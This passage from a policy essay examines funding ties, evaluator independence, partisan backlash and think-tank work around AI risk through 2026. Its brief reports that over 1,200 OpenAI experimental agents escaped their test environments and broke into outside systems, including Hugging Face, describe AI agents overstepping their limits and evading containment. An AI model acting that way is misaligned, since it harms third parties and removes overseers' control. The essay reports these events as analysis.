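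Levine replied that the foundation also supported many people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. CSET supports his point, since most of its staff worked on other subjects. RAND could also refuse the funder more easily than CSET. The federal government supplies more than half of RAND's money, according to *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a critical report from Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group. Losing Open Philanthropy would have hurt RAND's work on AI but almost certainly would not have closed the organization.

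Gifts to RAND continued after the article. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million in October 2023, the month the article appeared. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million the following July and later another $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* adds $2.5 million in May 2025. With the earlier gifts, the total under Matheny comes to $46 million, including a biosecurity gift that Open Philanthropy puts at $14 million but Politico had reported as $10 million. Matheny could spend all of it as he saw fit, so the funder had limited control over particular projects and relied heavily on its trust in him.

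By contrast, CSET's list of 2025 donors does not include its original funder. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, but Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out that another think-tank head, CNAS chief executive Richard Fontaine, is one of the four current trustees. A think tank that advises the government on export controls and AI rules therefore has a leader with duties at a company those rules affect, though this doesn't show that CNAS favours Anthropic.

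### Money from AI companies' shares

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has tried to become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes its new funds for particular causes, which are open to donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. More donors would normally make grantees more independent, but many of the new donors probably made their money at AI companies.

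Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not list that year. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warned that funding for independent scrutiny of AI would come to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Her example was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berger also told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation and the OpenAI Foundation worked on many of the same causes, and that the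 foundation had hired one of his colleagues.

Bass (2026), a hostile critic, claims that the value of Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If he is even roughly right, Moskovitz's 2023 promise is no longer enough. Moskovitz can't keep the profit, but the groups he funds can expect larger grants if Anthropic does well. Bass says one of these groups is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and concludes that it cannot assess Anthropic honestly. That goes too far, because an evaluator that missed a serious fault would lose the reputation it depends on. But an evaluator funded this way should tell readers about the shares.

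Evaluators' independence matters more now that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Twelve research organisations calling themselves the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter asking AI companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that, with a few exceptions, the twelve shared funders and staff with the industry and with effective altruist charities. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the twelve, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

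Hedley's career is also good preparation for the job, and few people could evaluate an advanced model without having worked at an AI company or for one of these funders. A levy on AI companies could pay for evaluators whom the companies did not choose, but Congress has not created such a levy. Universities are only partly independent of AI money, since Anthropic is now offering $200 million to the social sciences. O'Connor (2026) warned her fellow academics about this in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*.

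### Whether distant dangers crowd out present harms

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who opposed licensing, told Politico that the funder's network was fixated on speculative harms. She worried that lawmakers would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar argument. He had helped write the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was about the harms of systems already in use.

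The critics first question the evidence. Venkatasubramanian called the talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such events were and how anyone knew. Open Philanthropy had never claimed to know, and Karnofsky's 2016 case for spending on AI did not depend on a disaster being likely. The description "science fiction" also fits less well now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. This was far from extinction, but it was a loss of control over AI, which was mostly theoretical in 2023.

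The argument also depends on the claim that Congress can attend to only one AI problem. Venkatasubramanian expected it to act once and then lose interest: "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Research organizations can do both by hiring more analysts, but Congress has a fixed number of days for votes and hearings.

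Congress's later record gives the critics little support. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic risk. It has done little about biased algorithms or privacy either, but it had neglected both for years before anyone there talked about extinction.

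Critics have stronger grounds to complain about money and organisation. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was no match for a network that was "so organized" and had one main funder. A congressional office that accepts a fellow at no cost who specialises in catastrophic risk will probably hear more about catastrophic risk, even if nobody in the office becomes less worried about discrimination.

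### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

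Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read either five headlines with short introductions or nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

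The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. In every group, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them than existential ones.

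One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would appear to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. It also did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate several harms instead of one.

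The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction does not replace other fears in people's minds, but weaker evidence about Washington. A participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a committee chair who holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, not legislators who had spent years with advisers from one network. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A closer test would count committees' hearings and bills on each subject before and after a catastrophic-risk fellow arrived.

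*Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Evidence since then suggests the editors did not need to worry that such talk would make the public complacent about bias or lost jobs.

### Whether licensing protects large firms

Raji also objected to licensing because only some companies could afford to comply. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had ties to the funder whose grantees were recommending licences.

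Levine replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most, because start-ups and independent researchers build less dangerous systems and would need no licence. Whether he or Raji is right depends on how much a firm spends on training. Suppose a licence costs $10 million and applies to any model that costs more than $100 million to train. A start-up with a $5 million model pays nothing, as Levine said. The licence adds 1 percent to the costs of a company spending $1 billion, but almost 10 percent to those of a challenger spending just over $100 million. The rule would spare small firms but make it harder for one of them to catch up with the largest.

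Some supporters of licensing wanted fewer developers. Alstott's licensing plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. A government can watch three laboratories more easily than 30, and anyone who fears an escaped or stolen model has a reason to prefer three. To answer Raji honestly, supporters therefore have to defend the claim that the added safety is worth some loss of competition, which Levine avoided doing.

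The two companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The funder's grantees were therefore recommending a policy that one of the two companies publicly rejected, which counts against the claim that they were working for the profits of the funder's friends. Congress never adopted licensing, so nobody has been able to measure its effect on competition.

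### From both parties to one

Washington's AI risk advisers had tried to work with both parties, sending the fellows, briefings and model bills described above to Republican as well as Democratic offices. But the people involved leaned left. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), 70 percent placed themselves on the left. The field's best-known successes came under President Biden, through his appointees.

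The funding reinforced this. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for conservative projects and recommended them to donors, but for a time Good Ventures declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. It later agreed to consider more of them, but by then Republicans had won the 2024 election, and the field had fewer allies in the new administration than it would need. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles non-profits, calls Coefficient Giving "left-of-center".

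In 2024, Senator Cruz attacked RAND's work on Biden's order. Anthropic became the main target in 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of making "woke AI". Dario Amodei replied in a long public statement that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported American leadership in AI, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In September 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic's backers had given $174 million to Democrats.

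Reporters also examined the Tarbell Center, a non-profit that pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI at established newsrooms. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell's director said that neither the center nor its donors controlled what fellows wrote. The center told Semafor, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that it kept a strict firewall between donors and fellows' reporting. Critics could reply that a donor can still influence coverage by deciding which subject gets an extra reporter. A similar objection applies to Horizon, which had given much the same answer about its fellows in Congress.

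### The attacks of September 2026

The administration began to attack effective altruism by name in mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several heads of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, wrote that the administration objected mainly because it feared falling behind China. Forlini added that it also feared slower AI development would bring down the stock market. The campaign also used memes, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the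 Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei among the people who had built the network. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela has said she doesn't identify with the term. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to distance itself from effective altruism, but many of its early staff and funders had close ties to the movement.

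Conservative writers tried to show that the public alarm was organised. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traced the backers of groups that had issued warnings. The Foundation for Freedom Online compared AI safety experts to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation, whom it regards as censors. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for a conservative student paper at Stanford, described a "premeditated effort". It focused on a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter.

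Wang shows that the organisers knew one another and shared funders. His evidence includes Hedley's EA Forum account, open since 2015, and his 2016 conference talk. None of this shows that the organisers created the alarm. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and advocates of any cause would use such an event. The sponsors of the two bills that Wang links to the incident came from different parties.

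Some of the figures in circulation are less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and given $611 million to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the *New York Post*'s account of the report deceptive. Most of Coefficient Giving's spending has gone to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health, so the $5.9 billion figure is probably a poor measure of spending on AI. The *Post* also quoted the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, as a critic of the "doomers". OpenAI denies any corporate connection to that group, according to the newsletter Obsolete, although OpenAI's president is a major donor to the group's sister super PAC.

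### Critics on the left and among the worried

Writers on the left also had complaints. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article by Wimbish and Dayen (2026) in *The American Prospect*, said that Coxon's warning had set off a "mass panic" in which nobody could make sound policy. Amodei had suggested letting the largest companies coordinate a slowdown, which Wimbish and Dayen saw as the beginning of a cartel. They suspected the companies of wanting a slowdown because their own spending was too fast. The two writers preferred enforcing existing laws. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power.

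Some people who fear AI as much as Coxon want nothing to do with effective altruism either. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines.

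These critics contradict each other about the movement's purpose. Conservatives say it is trying to stop the AI industry, the left says it serves the industry, and Williams says it is unable to stop the industry. All of them are suspicious of its ties to Anthropic, and those ties are real. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that by November the movement was trying to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

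### Whether the move to Washington caused the backlash

A fight over AI was probably coming anyway. Fortune (2026) observed that data centres were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. There was no public anger to add force to his warning. By 2026 voters were angry about data centres, jobs and chatbots, none of which had much to do with think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed one declaration on AI policy. Investors and the White House had a lot to lose from regulation and would have opposed it whoever proposed it.

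The White House memo was aimed mainly at Amodei, who runs a company in San Francisco and had fallen out with the administration over other matters. This also counts against blaming the move to Washington, because the White House could have attacked his warnings and old friendships even if the researchers had all stayed in Oxford and Berkeley.

The work in Washington gave opponents better material. Without it, Cruz could not have accused RAND of drafting a president's order, and reporters could not have counted fellows in Senate offices. The habit of playing down extinction risk made this worse, because a connection looks more sinister when a reporter uncovers it than when an adviser mentions it. The memo reads much like the reaction Habryka feared in 2023.

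The move to Washington helped determine whom the administration would blame, though it did not start the conflict. More funders and more Republican staff before 2025 would have made the charge of partisanship harder to sustain. They would not have prevented it, since Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit a much wider public anxiety before it led to legislation.

The attacks have not clearly worked. A Politico poll taken after they began found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, though one poll can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. Two weeks after the Defense Department's post, Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies.

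## What universities and the Bay Area offered that Washington did not

The people who moved to Washington gained access to officials. They gave up peer review, some freedom to choose their own questions, everyday contact with the engineers who build AI, and part of their standing with other governments.

### Questions no official had asked

CSET took its topics from officials, and even its focus on AI depended on their interest. Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that AI might "do a bit of a blockchain" and stop being relevant, in which case CSET would move on to another technology. FHI's researchers in Oxford looked for subjects that deserved attention and were not getting it. According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, when most mainstream thinkers did not think AI was progressing very fast. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*,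 five years later. Few think tanks could have let their director spend that long on a problem no official had raised.

Some of the Future of Humanity Institute's ideas later turned up in policy work. The institute's closing statement lists a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom among its key papers. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two equally good labs compete for a prize worth 100, which only the winner gets. A lab that skips its safety tests will beat one that runs them, but it has a 20 percent chance of an accident that makes the prize worthless. If both labs run the tests, each can expect 50. If only one skips them, it can expect 80 and its rival gets nothing. If both skip them, each can expect 40. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, but when both skip them, both end up worse off than if they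 had run them.

Saif Khan's proposal to withhold chips from reckless developers rests on similar reasoning. Khan could have thought of this himself, but he knew the Oxford researchers. He and seven others wrote a review of the American government's tools for influencing AI, which appears in GovAI's report for 2021.

In February 2017, FHI also held a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to a report by Toner and 25 co-authors from 14 institutions. She recalled that the participants had expected people to fake videos for political purposes. By the time the report came out a year later, people were already using the technique to make pornography. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers such images, though Congress was probably responding to the victims rather than to the workshop.

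In Britain, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought FHI's work on existential risk to general readers, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021. That year FHI also helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Politicians had noticed the work, but mentioning it in speeches did not make it government policy.

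Oxford may not deserve much of the credit for this freedom. In its first decade, FHI often had to work on topics that grants would fund, such as human enhancement, for which it had a European Union grant. Its staff could follow their own interests once Open Philanthropy gave them money with few conditions. CSET also had general support from Open Philanthropy, so it could have studied superintelligence if its staff had wanted to.

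Freedom also produces a lot of work that no government can use. The journalist Tom Ough (2024) reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's researchers used their whiteboards to work out what interstellar war would involve and what music would be like in a world with more than one dimension of time. FHI limited its spending on hires who didn't work out by giving people two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, offering extensions to only about 30 percent of them. Even so, anyone who funds such an institute has to pay for many ideas to get one that matters.

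### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI's researchers could choose their questions, but they could not freely hire or spend money. They joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. When Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was still unspent.

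The faculty had reasons to be annoyed with FHI. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Ough describes staff who travelled without risk assessments and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg also thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics.

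FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which made matters worse. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter that criticised Bostrom's management, and the letter reached the faculty. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had written in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views.

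Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had not affected the decision. The university gave Ough only a general statement, so most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. Hostility to the subject probably does not fully explain the closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which did more conventional research on similar questions in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024.

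The move to Washington had little to do with FHI's closure. FHI kept growing after CSET opened in January 2019 and reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It also had more money than the faculty would let it spend. Some people with Oxford connections joined CSET, but FHI could have replaced them if the faculty had let it hire.

FHI's troubles may have helped move the work to Washington. After GovAI left Oxford in 2021, its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that it had more flexibility in hiring and fundraising and wanted to help connect research with policy. It has since run fellowships in Washington, which would have been much harder to organise from inside a philosophy faculty.

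### Working near the people who build AI

Berger and Oehlsen point out that AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The company's engineers therefore find out first, then any outside testers with early access, and most policy staff only when the company releases the model. Even specialists can be years behind. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study that asked experts and forecasters about AI's abilities in biology. Language models had already passed some thresholds that the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030.

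People near the labs also know how researchers are likely to react to a rule. In 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, saying it feared misuse of the full version. Many researchers were outraged, and Toner cited their reaction when she argued against government limits on publishing.

Officials cannot work out from a model's test results how many lives are at stake. In December 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to estimate this for biological weapons. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. He estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five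 forecasters reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

Engineers' knowledge is of little use to Congress if they never talk to anyone there. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), a Bay Area safety researcher, writes that he and many people he talks to treat Washington as outside their control. Their discussions of the competition between AI companies tend to end with "well I guess we need more regulation", as though they had no say in what it would be.

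His main example is a plan in some bills for the government to license independent evaluators. People involved in the drafting told him that evaluators might have to be for-profit companies, wait some time before hiring anyone who had left a leading lab, or refuse money from funders with ties to the labs. Depending on which conditions applied, the law could exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The conversations were private, and he could not name the speakers or share a draft, so it is hard to tell how likely any of these conditions is to become law.

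Two of the conditions respond to reasonable doubts about evaluators' ties to the labs. But a long waiting period would keep out many of the few people qualified to do the work. Excluding non-profits would not make evaluators more independent, because a company that sells tests to AI labs has to keep its customers happy. An engineer could explain this to a congressional aide in one meeting. According to ethanelasky, aides want to hear from current and former lab employees, and an engineer would need only several hours to read the bills, form a view and visit a local office.

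Closeness to the labs can also distort people's judgment in ways unrelated to friendships or shares. Schneider told Toner on ChinaTalk in 2025 that AI engineers were the most optimistic about what AI could do, and perhaps "a little high on their own supply". Toner suggested this was partly because programmers can give a model most of what it needs by pasting in the relevant code, while many other jobs depend on unwritten knowledge. People who mostly know programmers may therefore expect other work to change just as fast. They were right about programming, where, according to GovAI, experienced software engineers were handing more and more of their work to AI by early 2026.

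Washington can also get some of this knowledge by hiring people from the labs or asking them for advice, as CSET did from the start. Federal testers now examine some models before release, so they probably know more about those models than most safety researchers in Berkeley do.

### Standing outside the United States

The organisers of the 2017 workshop on malicious uses wanted a report that people in any country could support, so they concentrated on obvious wrongdoers and left out government surveillance. Two years later, Toner thought China's actions in Xinjiang would make surveillance much harder to leave out. She also said it was probably difficult to hold views that both the Chinese and American governments would accept. A researcher who wanted to work closely with Chinese experts would have to censor herself more, while Toner's nine months in Beijing might make it harder for her to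 get an American security clearance.

A report on how the United States can keep its lead in AI may be useful at the Pentagon, but Chinese officials would have good reason to read it as a plan against their country. Officials in Brussels or London may find that it covers laws that don't apply to them. Toner described GovAI, then still part of Oxford, as more global than CSET and as looking at "a little bit bigger picture issues."

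Oxford still does this kind of work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* list includes papers on topics for US-China talks, the EU's code of practice for AI companies, and how the G20 countries could share computing power. Several deal with verification. If two rival countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check what the other was doing in its data centres, but neither would trust the other's chips. An April 2026 paper is about identifying all the data entering and leaving a computing cluster under those conditions. American officials have little use for such a method until their government wants an agreement, but it might take years to develop.

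Still, an Oxford address does not make anyone neutral, since Britain shares intelligence with the United States and Chinese officials know it. An organisation can also work on American policy and be useful in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, works on both American and EU law. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that its director, Christoph Winter, gave legal advice to the EU's AI office on the code of practice and testified before the European Parliament.

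Talks with China also raise the problem of what to discuss. Toner, who visited Shanghai for an AI conference in 2025, told ChinaTalk that the two countries did not agree on what the problem was, and that even the Chinese organisers of one private discussion were divided over whether to talk only about superintelligence. A neutral host could bring the two sides together but could not settle these disagreements.

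### Who does what in 2026

| Place | Main work | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Advice on bills, export controls and military AI; fellowships; lobbying | Congress and federal agencies |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Building the leading models, testing them and studying how they go wrong; funding | AI companies and technical researchers |
| Oxford and London | International agreements, British and EU rules, standards for managing risk | Governments, AI companies and other researchers |

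The table makes the division look sharper than it is. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had published 12 papers in 2026 by early November, the latest a technical one on understanding AI models from the inside. In the Bay Area, MIRI now promotes an international treaty.

GovAI is the hardest to place. It began in Oxford but is now an American charity with a British subsidiary, and its board includes Toner and Jeffrey Ding, who teaches in Washington. In its *Annual Report 2024*, GovAI said it planned to do more work for American policymakers. The following year its staff studied how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, and found that data centres cost about the same to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. They also wrote about British and EU rules and opened an office in London. Seventy-four people took part in GovAI's three-month fellowships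 in 2025, with groups in London and Washington, and GovAI planned to expand its presence in Washington in 2026.

People in all three places sometimes work on the same idea, such as the "if-then" commitment, a company's promise to take specific precautions if its model develops a particular dangerous ability. Berger and Oehlsen credit its development to METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in the Bay Area, Google DeepMind and a government department in London, and the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. GovAI's researchers have since studied how outsiders could check whether companies keep such promises. Congress may decide which outsiders are allowed to check if it passes one of the bills that ethanelasky describes.
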